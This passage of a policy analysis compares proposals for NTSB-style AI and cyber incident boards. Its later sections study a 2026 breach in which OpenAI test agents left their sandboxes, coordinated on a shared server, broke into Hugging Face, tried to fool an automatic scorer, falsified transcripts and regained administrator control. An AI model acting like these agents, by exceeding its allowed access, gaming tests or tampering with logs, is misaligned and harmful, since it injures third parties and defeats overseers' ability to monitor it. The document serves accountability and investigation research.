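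| Independence | Separate from the regulator | Modelled on the NTSB, with priority over other investigating agencies | The investigating agency also issues the orders | Run by the office that grants regulatory relief |
| Use in court | Bars the board's conclusions from damages suits but not the facts | Legal protection for certain confidential information | Not addressed | Companies pledge to publish findings |
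| Force of findings | Recommendations | Public findings, on the NTSB pattern | Binding on all relevant developers | Voluntary |
| Staffing | About 400 staff, plus experts from the parties | Its own experts, plus groups such as METR | Left open | Officials, developers and industry experts |

The NTSB has the simplest trigger for an investigation. Congress charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, and whether an aircraft has crashed is rarely in dispute. AI law does not yet have a comparably clear trigger. Sidhu and colleagues found that most official definitions of an AI incident, including those of the OECD and the European Union's AI Act, require harm to have occurred already. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. No injuries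 have been reported from the Hugging Face breach. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI makes the initial judgment about whether the July events met that standard.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask when a single AI incident begins and ends, and how to count a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model. Aviation investigators seldom face this problem, since each crash has a place and a time. If an AI board investigated only when enough people were harmed at once, it could miss a fault that did a little damage in thousands of places. Arnold and Llerena's promise that investigations would stay "bound to the incident" would be hard to apply to such a fault. The NTSB might never have found the pattern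 of close encounters near Washington if Congress had limited it to investigating the events of one night.

Ortega's design would require the most of the agency's staff, who would have to reproduce attacks and use the model's internal workings to find new ones. Few people can do this, and AI companies employ many of them. Ortega says he does not consider whether an agency could build this capacity, which is a large gap because his design depends on it. Arnold and Llerena propose borrowing experts, and the NTSB's statute already lets the board hire them temporarily.

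A board could borrow staff from only a few organisations, and these also work with the AI companies. Anthropic has asked METR to help it understand escapes by Anthropic's models. Singh (2026) notes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. This access should give more people the understanding of frontier systems that a board would need. But an evaluator who had spent a year inside a company and missed the fault that led to an accident should not help to investigate that accident.

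### Learning and accountability

Sipics and the NTSB both separate investigation from punishment, on the theory that people tell investigators more if they won't be punished for it. There is some evidence that fear of lawsuits already keeps AI failures secret. In a note on why companies do not contribute to its catalogue, the AI Incident Database points out that recording an incident means recording a harm, which a plaintiff needs in order to sue. The companies know the most about the causes of their failures and have the most to lose by writing them down. The same reluctance would probably limit the voluntary national reporting hub that Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed. A board that kept its conclusions out of court would remove one reason for silence. Subpoenas can't fully replace candour, because investigators have to know what to ask for, as the TWA case showed.

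Others worry that this approach lets companies off too easily. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to AI companies describing the July breach as the work of rogue or misaligned agents. They fear that an inquiry into the model's behaviour, instead of the environment OpenAI designed and its managers' decisions, would help the company defend itself. An official report saying that the agents had behaved surprisingly would help a lawyer argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

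Branch says such a report might neglect OpenAI's decisions. By his account, the company chose to develop a model with these capabilities, set the conditions and objectives of the test, and deliberately left off safeguards intended to contain the model. Singh similarly argues that calling the agents "rogue" presents their autonomy as the cause and obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. On this view, a blame-free inquiry benefits the company and harms the people whose systems its agents broke into.

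Defenders of the NTSB model can reply that the board names organisations even though it cannot assign legal blame, as it did with the FAA after the Washington collision and Boeing after the Alaska Airlines accident. An NTSB-style investigation of the July breach would presumably examine who approved the test, why the safeguards were off and why the agents' activity went unnoticed for days. Arnold and Llerena want their agency to cover the company's conduct as well as the technical facts. The danger Nguyen and colleagues identify is real, but it arises when investigations are too narrow, and Congress could guard against it by requiring the board to examine management decisions.

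A harder objection is that limiting the use of the board's reports could leave victims with little recourse. Similar limits on NTSB reports do victims relatively little harm because airlines answer to the FAA and to courts with long experience of air crashes. Someone harmed by an AI system has no equivalent regulator, and the developer may hold almost all the evidence. Without the board's report, a victim could struggle to prove the cause. A published explanation would not pay for medical treatment, and in Utah the relief that the state had granted the company might even make a claim harder.

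The NTSB's compromise largely answers this. Litigants can use the factual record but not the Board's findings on cause, so a victim's lawyer could show a jury what the AI agents did and which safeguards were off, and have an independent expert argue about the cause. For AI, much would depend on the statutory protection for confidential information that Arnold and Llerena would allow. If it covered only model weights and security details, victims would lose little. If it covered logs, test settings and internal approvals, the public docket would be nearly empty, and the company would gain far more protection than airlines have. Congress would need to define the protected information carefully, and developers would lobby over the definition.

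Arnold and Llerena want a single agency to have priority, which raises a similar difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues list a Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission among those already investigating the July breach. State attorneys general are also investigating, some jointly and four (in Florida, Montana, Alabama and California) on their own. Priority could mean that the board sees the evidence first, which is reasonable. If it meant that the others had to wait for the board's report, enforcement could stall for a year or more. With so many prosecutors and regulators interested, an engineer would probably bring a lawyer to the board's interview whatever its rules on blame. An AI board should expect less candour than the NTSB gets, at least until courts and regulators have settled what companies are liable for.

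### Recommendations and orders

The NTSB can usually send its recommendations to a regulator with the power to act on them. The FAA may refuse a recommendation, but it can also turn it into a rule for every airline. No federal agency has that authority over frontier models, so an AI board could do little more than send its recommendations to the developers and to Congress.

The best argument for Ortega's binding orders is that they apply to all developers at once, whereas a developer that adopts an expensive safeguard alone may lose time to competitors that ignore the same advice. Branch argues that voluntary risk management cannot be adequate when the companies making the decisions have the greatest commercial incentive to move quickly. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, an open letter to lawmakers, complains that companies are building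 powerful systems without any legally binding standards. On this view, a board that could only make recommendations might write excellent reports on failures but would have no power to stop them. The NTSB's experience since the Washington collision supports this view, since most of its recommendations were still open ten months after the board adopted them, even though aviation has a regulator.

One argument for having a board issue recommendations rather than orders is that, after a single accident, it may misunderstand the cause or propose a bad remedy. Recipients can explain why a recommendation is wrong and decline it, whereas an order would spread the mistake across the industry. In Ortega's hypothetical example, the agency requires all developers to run tests derived from the failure of one classifier. A developer that screens its model differently might pass those tests and be no safer.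 Ortega does say that the agency's demands should be proportionate to the threat, though he leaves the details to later work.

An agency with both powers would also have a conflict of interest. Ortega's fix for developers making too few claims would worsen that conflict. If the agency had reviewed a national security case before release, and an incident then showed that one of the case's claims was false, the agency would be investigating its own review. The NTSB could blame the FAA for the Washington collision partly because the NTSB had never approved the helicopter route.

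Ortega's examples from nuclear power show that one agency can investigate accidents and make rules, and that the results can be substantial. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant. But it could do this because it was already a permanent regulator with a continuing relationship with every plant operator, whereas an AI incident agency would deal with developers mainly after something had gone wrong. The commission was also sometimes slow to act. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to a research programme, but new fire safety rules followed only in 1980, and several generations of AI models can be released in five years.

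The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* observes that agencies need time to carry out an aviation safety bill after Congress passes it, but can start on the NTSB's recommendations without waiting for Congress. AI developers could also adopt recommendations without waiting for legislation, and a company that has just suffered an embarrassing breach may well do so. The difficulty is getting companies that have not had a breach to act before they repeat the mistake, which is the purpose of a recommendation.

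Congress could strengthen the board's recommendations, without giving it power to issue orders, by requiring frontier developers to answer them in writing, as the Department of Transportation must answer the NTSB, and to publish their answers. This would cost little and would let customers, insurers and courts see which companies had declined which advice. But it would not force anyone to act, and the FAA has for years given unsatisfactory replies and carried on. Singh's question about what companies must do in response to an evaluator's findings would still lack an enforceable answer. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation, treating an inquiry as a step towards a regulator rather than a replacement for one.

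In an emergency, someone may have to act before anyone knows the cause. Ortega cites the FAA's closure of US airspace on 11 September 2001, within an hour of the first aircraft hitting the World Trade Center. The NTSB has no such power and, as an investigator, doesn't need it. If AI agents were attacking outside networks, the government would want an official who could order the developer to shut them down that day. That authority fits an operational agency better than a board that will later have to judge whether the official used it well. The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its review board, which could not issue orders, inside an operational agency.

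## The Cyber Safety Review Board and its proposed successor

The ROOT CAUSE Act would be the federal government's second attempt to create a body like the NTSB for software. The first was the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which the Department of Homeland Security launched in February 2022. The board completed three reviews before the department dismissed its members in January 2025. No government has yet tried the NTSB model on AI, so the CSRB's three years are the closest available test of it.

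### Early doubts

In February 2018, at a House hearing on data breaches, Representative Denny Heck asked whether the country needed a counterpart to the NTSB for computer networks. Paul Rosenzweig, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute think tank, took up the idea that May in *The NTSB as a Model for Cybersecurity*, which proposed a "wholly independent" Computer Network Safety Board. The board would find the probable cause of intrusions such as the one at the credit bureau Equifax, and like the NTSB it would have no enforcement power.

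He expected the work to be harder than investigating crashes. He cited more than 53,000 security incidents and 2,200 breaches in a single year, far too many to investigate. Congress would therefore need to set a threshold based on the number of victims, the financial loss or both, which he admitted would be arbitrary. Digital evidence might not point to one cause. He thought companies would also need more legal protection than airlines get, because a breach investigation depends more on their cooperation and because the rule keeping NTSB reports out of court had eroded.

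Rosenzweig also pointed out that hackers adapt. An NTSB report on a cracked turbine blade does not change how blades fail, but a public report on a network's weakness gives attackers a new target. He concluded that such a board could promise only to reduce risk. The same is true of AI when people deliberately misuse a model, since they will look for a way round each new safeguard. Adaptation matters less when a model fails without being attacked.

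In May 2021, President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity called for a review board. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*, the order modelled the board on the NTSB, and Senator Mark Warner had advocated such a panel. Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official who by then ran cybersecurity policy at Rosenzweig's think tank, was sceptical. She said in R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* that "the timelines alone" would make a cyber NTSB almost impossible. She wanted the government to settle who does what during an incident before creating new panels.

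Bolton was too pessimistic about the timelines. The board finished its first review in about five months and its third in about eight, whereas a major NTSB investigation takes a year or more.

### Three reviews

The executive order told the board to start with SolarWinds, an espionage campaign in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies through a software company's updates. The board never reviewed it. Its first review covered a flaw discovered in late 2021 in Log4j, a free component that a wide range of software uses to record activity. The SolarWinds hackers had reached the Department of Homeland Security, so the change of subject spared the department an examination, whatever the motive.

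The Log4j report, published in July 2022, warned that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer. The second review, published in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large technology companies mainly by tricking employees and taking over their phone numbers. The third review covered Microsoft.

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They accessed the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They used a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired to forge the digital tokens that prove who is logging in. The State Department noticed the intrusion, partly because it paid for detailed logs that many other customers did not have.

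The board's report, published in April 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. It blamed a series of errors at the company and a security culture that needed an overhaul. In September 2023 Microsoft had written that the key probably leaked in a file created when one of its systems crashed. The report revealed that the company later told the board it had no evidence the file contained the key, and that it corrected its post only in March 2024, after the board had pressed it repeatedly. When the report came out, nobody had established how the hackers got the key, and Microsoft no longer had logs that might have shown this.

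Microsoft acted on much of this. In May 2024 it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and told staff to put security ahead of new features. Its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. No law required Microsoft to do any of this, or even to reply. It sells to most federal agencies, and fear of losing that business probably led it to make changes that a regulator could require in aviation. Unlike the NTSB, the board did not publish grades of the replies to its recommendations, so customers had to rely largely on Microsoft's own account of its progress.

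### Borrowed members and voluntary evidence

The CSRB's members were senior officials and private experts who had other full-time jobs. The private members served without pay, and the board depended on CISA for staff and funding. The board completed three reviews in three years, which was reasonable for such a body but left little time for follow-up.

Some private-sector members worked for competitors of the companies under review. The deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft in email and cloud services. Dmitri Alperovitch, the acting deputy chair for the Exchange review, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft rival, and left it in 2020. Microsoft accepted the findings, but a company that wanted to dismiss them could have pointed to his career. The NTSB also borrows experts from industry but keeps them out of the analysis, whereas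 industry experts on the CSRB helped write the conclusions.

The Washington Times (2024) observed that such conflicts would be hard to remove, because security specialists move between government and private firms and the government is a customer of the leading firms. An AI board would have the same problem, since many of the people who could interpret a frontier developer's logs have worked for that developer or a competitor.

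The board could only ask for evidence. Microsoft cooperated fully, but it had a large government business to protect. A company with less government business could have declined without penalty.

### The department's draft bill

In 2023 the department sent Congress a draft law to address some of these weaknesses. CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* would have written the board into law, given it permanent staff and let the chair issue subpoenas. It would also have let the board start a review by a two-thirds vote. Under the executive order, only the president or the secretary of homeland security could do so.

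The chair would first have to request information. If the response was inadequate, two-thirds of the federal members voting could approve a subpoena, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce it. Private members could recommend a subpoena but could not deliberate or vote on it, so a company's competitors would have no vote on whether to subpoena it. The board could not subpoena a government agency at any level, a serious gap for a body meant to review agencies' responses to breaches. A similar limit might have hampered the NTSB's inquiry into the FAA after the Washington collision.

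The draft gave companies a strong reason to respond to the first request rather than wait for a subpoena. Material they supplied voluntarily would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and regulators could not base an enforcement action on it alone. Litigants could not use the submission in court, though they could still seek the company's underlying records. Material the board obtained by subpoena would have none of these automatic protections.

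The draft's legal protections went further than the NTSB's. Both keep the board's report out of damages suits, but the NTSB also puts its factual evidence in a public docket, where victims can find it. Under the draft, victims would have had to work out for themselves which documents to ask a court for. Rosenzweig had argued for stronger protection than the NTSB offers, which would have left less information on the public record.

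Another clause would have let the board use an existing law on stored communications to require email and cloud providers to preserve records. This power is a limited version of an airline's duty to preserve wreckage. It would not have recovered logs that Microsoft had already discarded.

The draft barred private members from any review in which their employer had a financial interest. They would be unpaid and serve two-year terms, which could be extended for up to two more. Read strictly, the recusal rule could exclude people from every big competitor of the company under review. In a market as concentrated as cloud computing or frontier AI, that might remove most people with relevant experience.

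At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, disagreed about subpoena power with John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies. Herr called it "a basic and useful mechanism" for cases where a company has profits to protect, The Washington Times reported. In his written testimony, Herr (2024) called the board unfinished and noted that the NTSB had also taken decades of dispute to reach its present form.

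Congress did not pass the draft, which addressed the problem of uncooperative companies much better than the problem of an uncooperative secretary. The board would have remained inside the department. The secretary would have appointed all its members, chosen its chair and received its reports, with a duty to share "the report (or portions thereof)" with affected parties and the public.

### The dismissals of January 2025

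On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the CSRB. His memo cited the misuse of resources as a reason.

The dismissals interrupted the board's fourth review, which had recently begun. It concerned Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government that had penetrated American telecommunications companies. Four Democratic senators, including Warner, later asked Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, to reinstate the board. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*, they described the board as vital to national security and cited Salt Typhoon as the kind of threat it should address.

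The 2023 draft would have prevented only part of this. It required the secretary to maintain a board with permanent staff, who might have kept the evidence and continued some of the work. The draft did not restrict the secretary's power to remove members, and a new secretary could have replaced them and decided how much of the Salt Typhoon report to publish.

A statute does not fully protect the NTSB either. In May 2025 Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown. The Washington collision investigation continued because the agency still had its other members, several hundred employees and a legal duty to investigate the accident. The CSRB had no duty to finish its reviews, and hardly anyone remained to work on them once its members had gone.

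### What the ROOT CAUSE Act would change

According to ExecutiveGov, the ROOT CAUSE Act's National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would examine major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI or cyber terrorism.

| | CSRB, 2022–2025 | 2023 draft bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress | Act of Congress |
| Placement | Department of Homeland Security, with staff and money from CISA | Department of Homeland Security, with permanent staff | Inside CISA |
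| Who opens a review | President or secretary | President, secretary or two-thirds of the board | Majority vote of the board |
| Evidence | Voluntary | Subpoena, after a request fails | Rules on access to information |
| Protection for companies | No special statute | Report barred from damages suits, voluntary submissions shielded | No findings of civil or criminal liability |

The bill improves on the CSRB in some respects. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish by memo. A majority of members could vote to take up a case that the secretary would rather avoid. The bill would also require published criteria for choosing cases, so if the board passed over another SolarWinds that met them, outsiders could at least ask why. The NTSB must investigate every air crash, but a cyber board has to choose among thousands of breaches a year, and a majority that includes officials from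 affected agencies could still choose badly.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill has rules on access to information, but neither its article nor ExecutiveGov's mentions subpoena power. Whether the new board will have that power is the most important detail for Congress to settle. Without it, the board would depend on voluntary cooperation, as the CSRB did, and an AI developer with few government contracts would have less reason to cooperate than Microsoft had.

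The liability provision is also narrow. It would keep the board from deciding who was legally at fault, but it would not stop a plaintiff's lawyer from reading the board's findings to a jury. The NTSB's statute prohibits this, as would the 2023 draft. Unless the bill's rules on sensitive material include a similar bar, company lawyers will probably treat each interview as preparation for a lawsuit.

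Placing the board in CISA repeats the arrangement that failed in 2025 and adds a conflict of interest. CISA issues binding cybersecurity orders to civilian agencies, such as its June 2026 order to prioritise software fixes by risk. If hackers breached an agency through a flaw ranked as minor under that order, the board would have to judge CISA, its own host. A companion bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, would have CISA help agencies restrict, monitor and shut off the AI agents on their networks, so a failure of one of those agents could create the same conflict.

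CISA is also short of people. House Democrats say it has lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, since January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. The figure comes from the administration's opponents, though other reporting confirms that the agency has lost staff. It has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, and in November 2026 he nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir. A board that needed AI engineers would compete with the rest of the agency for them. Another companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would start a pilot programme to bring AI specialists into CISA.

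Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had already introduced a bill for a different kind of board in September 2026. His Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would be an independent body with subpoena power, public reports and a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would nominate its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. On paper, this design corrects most of the CSRB's faults and is much closer to the NTSB's. Markey's board could also investigate failures of government oversight, which would be awkward for a board inside CISA.

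Neither bill has much time before 3 January 2027, when the new Congress convenes with Democratic majorities in both chambers (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

### AI failures that are not cyber incidents

Although its name includes "and AI", the board proposed in the ROOT CAUSE Act would investigate major cyber incidents. What it could investigate would depend largely on how Congress defined them. The 2023 draft took its definition from the Homeland Security Act, under which an incident is an event that endangers information or an information system "without lawful authority". The breach at Hugging Face clearly meets this definition, since OpenAI's agents entered another company's servers without permission.

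Other AI failures would fall outside the definition. If Doctronic's system in Utah renewed a dangerous prescription and a patient was injured, no one would have entered a computer without authority and no data would have leaked. The definition would also exclude a model that gave a user dangerous advice on making a pathogen, or a chatbot that encouraged someone to harm himself. It is less clear whether it would cover an agent that tried to leave its sandbox and failed. The definition includes events that "imminently" endanger a system, and lawyers could argue over whether a blocked attempt did so.

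The technology outages that preceded the bill show why the definition of an incident matters. On 18 November, the day Luttrell and Torres introduced the bill, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee that he was "98% confident" hackers had not caused the outages. KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration* reports that officials blamed separate maintenance and technical changes, including an upgrade to the air traffic control system that overloaded old equipment and led to a nationwide halt on flights. The owners of these systems were entitled to change them, so the outages would probably not count as incidents under the 2023 definition. The NTSB, by contrast, investigates aircraft crashes that follow bad maintenance, and many of its most useful findings are about ordinary mistakes.

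Congress could define a major cyber incident to include serious disruption from any cause. That definition would cover the outages and an AI agent that deleted a hospital's records while following its instructions. It still would not cover the prescription case, where every computer worked but the advice was wrong.

Existing agencies can deal with some of these failures. The NTSB investigated the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees many medical products. This division of labour works less well for general-purpose models, because one fault in a model may contribute to a medical error, a bad legal filing and a security breach in the same month. Each agency would see one of the three, and the cyber board would have authority to investigate only the breach.

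## The Hugging Face breach as a test of accident investigation

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face has already had something like an accident investigation. OpenAI examined its own conduct, the nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and a Senate subcommittee asked questions. OpenAI decided what the outside reviewers could see, so the case is a fair test of how much an investigation can establish without a body like the NTSB.

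### What the agents did

In early July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work in order to measure the models at their most capable. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. To complete a task, an agent had to break into a target program and bring back a hidden code. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow the attack.

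OpenAI meant the sandboxes to keep the agents apart, but the agents all fetched software from one internal server. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages on that server on 8 July, and others soon found them. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, many of them about ways to cheat. Some agents found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in on 11 July. About 700 agents took part, reading private data and copying four private code repositories, before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

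METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its own network led its staff to Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the breach on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis, as Fortune (2026) reported.

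METR often describes the agents as believing or wanting something. Its evidence is their chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem before acting.

### Who controlled the evidence

| | NTSB after a major accident | Outside review of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | Congress gave the NTSB the job | OpenAI invited METR and Redwood |
| Team | More than 100 technical specialists on the largest inquiries | Three people |
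| Time | A year or more | Six days at OpenAI's offices, with drafting in between |
| Evidence | The NTSB holds the wreckage and recorders | OpenAI assembled the records and supplied them |
| Scope | Whatever the NTSB thinks relevant | Seven agreed questions, ending on 13 July |
| Power to compel answers | Subpoenas that courts enforce | None |
| Publication | A public docket of factual evidence | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

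An aircraft operator must leave the evidence untouched after an accident, but a company in the middle of an intrusion can't, because it has to stop the attack. OpenAI says that in the first hours of 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and began rebuilding the compromised machines. These steps were sensible, but they can destroy evidence. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had replaced the shared server after an outage, and the new one started without the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, but METR saw only one agent's transcript from before the change. An AI investigator would need a preservation rule that let a company contain an attack but specified what it had to copy first.

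METR and OpenAI agreed to the review on 29 July and planned two days of work. The reviewers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full record of the message board, which arrived late on the final day. They warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On a second visit, the reviewers took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI's own check found they covered roughly 30 percent. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search that the reviewers could understand and check. That raised coverage to just over 90 percent of the activity on the board. METR discovered only then that agents had falsified parts of the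 transcripts.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the reviewers back and for letting them question nine of its researchers, whom METR found forthcoming. But if OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would have a much weaker report. METR had no means of insisting on more, and on 3 August it had told the company that it was willing to proceed with the narrower records, provided it could describe their limits.

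METR's private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chain of thought, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model from the public version. METR says that, apart from the gaps it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It acknowledges that these concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. There is no sign that METR softened a finding, but outsiders can't check because the transcripts remained with OpenAI.

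### The questions OpenAI left out

The agreement covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the breach, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the breach belonged to a broader pattern.

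That last exclusion is probably the most damaging, because METR could not search for earlier close calls. A search of that kind redirected the NTSB's Washington inquiry. Agents had been leaving one another messages on the shared server since May, but the period in scope began on 26 June, and virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

The end date also limited the investigation. OpenAI chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face occurred that day. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the shared server's storage. They used the keys to regain administrator control, and from there they reached OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI describes this episode in its own report, but METR could not examine it. An investigator trying to learn why OpenAI's agents kept breaking out would have included it.

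METR had asked for something broader in July, when, according to The Decoder, it urged companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the worst to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. The investigators would ask what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's member of the team, still called the review an excellent precedent in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The review probably is an excellent precedent compared with the usual practice of AI companies.

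On 31 July a coalition of advocacy groups called for a congressional investigation. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions. OpenAI replied that it had investigated the breach and published its findings in detail. That reply appears to be the inquiry's main public result so far. Democrats will take control of the Senate and its committees in January. A Senate committee can issue subpoenas, so Congress had more power than METR to investigate the questions OpenAI had excluded. The federal agency that Arnold and Llerena propose would have had that power without depending on a senator's interest.

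OpenAI's reply is partly fair. Its technical report gives a detailed chronology that includes several embarrassing facts, but it contains much more about what the agents did than about why the staff made their decisions.

### Two accounts that nobody reconciled

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming OpenAI's claims was not part of the agreement. The two reports differ in places. METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model. If the creators are right, models must have passed some of the impossible tasks in some other way. In an NTSB investigation, a working group would settle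 such points before anyone wrote the analysis.

The reports also give different motives for the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's August report likewise describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

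METR's version is odder but well supported. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the hidden code for any task, so many of them no longer needed the answers. But after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they wrongly inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and received full marks without touching Hugging Face.

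To test its interpretation, METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifier tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete but not plainly wrong. This affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

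### What the records can prove

In investigating the breach, METR had the chain of thought of about 1,300 agents. Crash investigators have nothing comparable, because a cockpit voice recorder captures what pilots say but not what they think. Much of the agents' reasoning was strikingly frank. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

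Investigators also had an advantage over those studying a single crash, because they could compare hundreds of agents that had similar instructions but did not all behave alike. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but a different agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, or manipulating a person into giving access. The agent that vetoed it was apparently the one that had first got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private files.

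Because of this variation, an investigator can often find what made the behaviour more likely but not what made it happen. Even that requires a comparison with agents that behaved well. METR's main set of transcripts contained only agents that had used the message board, so METR could learn little from it about why most of the others never did. OpenAI could compare the two groups. It found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed there came from the 22 percent of tasks that no model had solved.

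Re-running the model would be the natural next step, as simulation was after the Washington collision. METR could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it also prevented anyone outside OpenAI from testing an explanation.

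The agents could also interfere with the records. Some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, hoping to fool the scorer. METR found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All were small, obvious tests, and METR saw no agent use the trick to hide something important. But its search missed some cases that it later found by other means, and more skilful falsification might leave no trace.

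OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those systems read different logs from the ones METR received. The message board records may also have been altered, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the server that held them. METR thinks material changes are unlikely but could not rule them out.

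The agents could not edit the stored transcripts, but they could tamper with the software that carried out their commands, so the logging system recorded false results. A reliable recorder for AI agents would have to monitor their actions from outside any machine they might control.

METR also struggled to analyse the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments that models process) and three people could not read them in six days. They handed most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested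 that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents had approved the plan.

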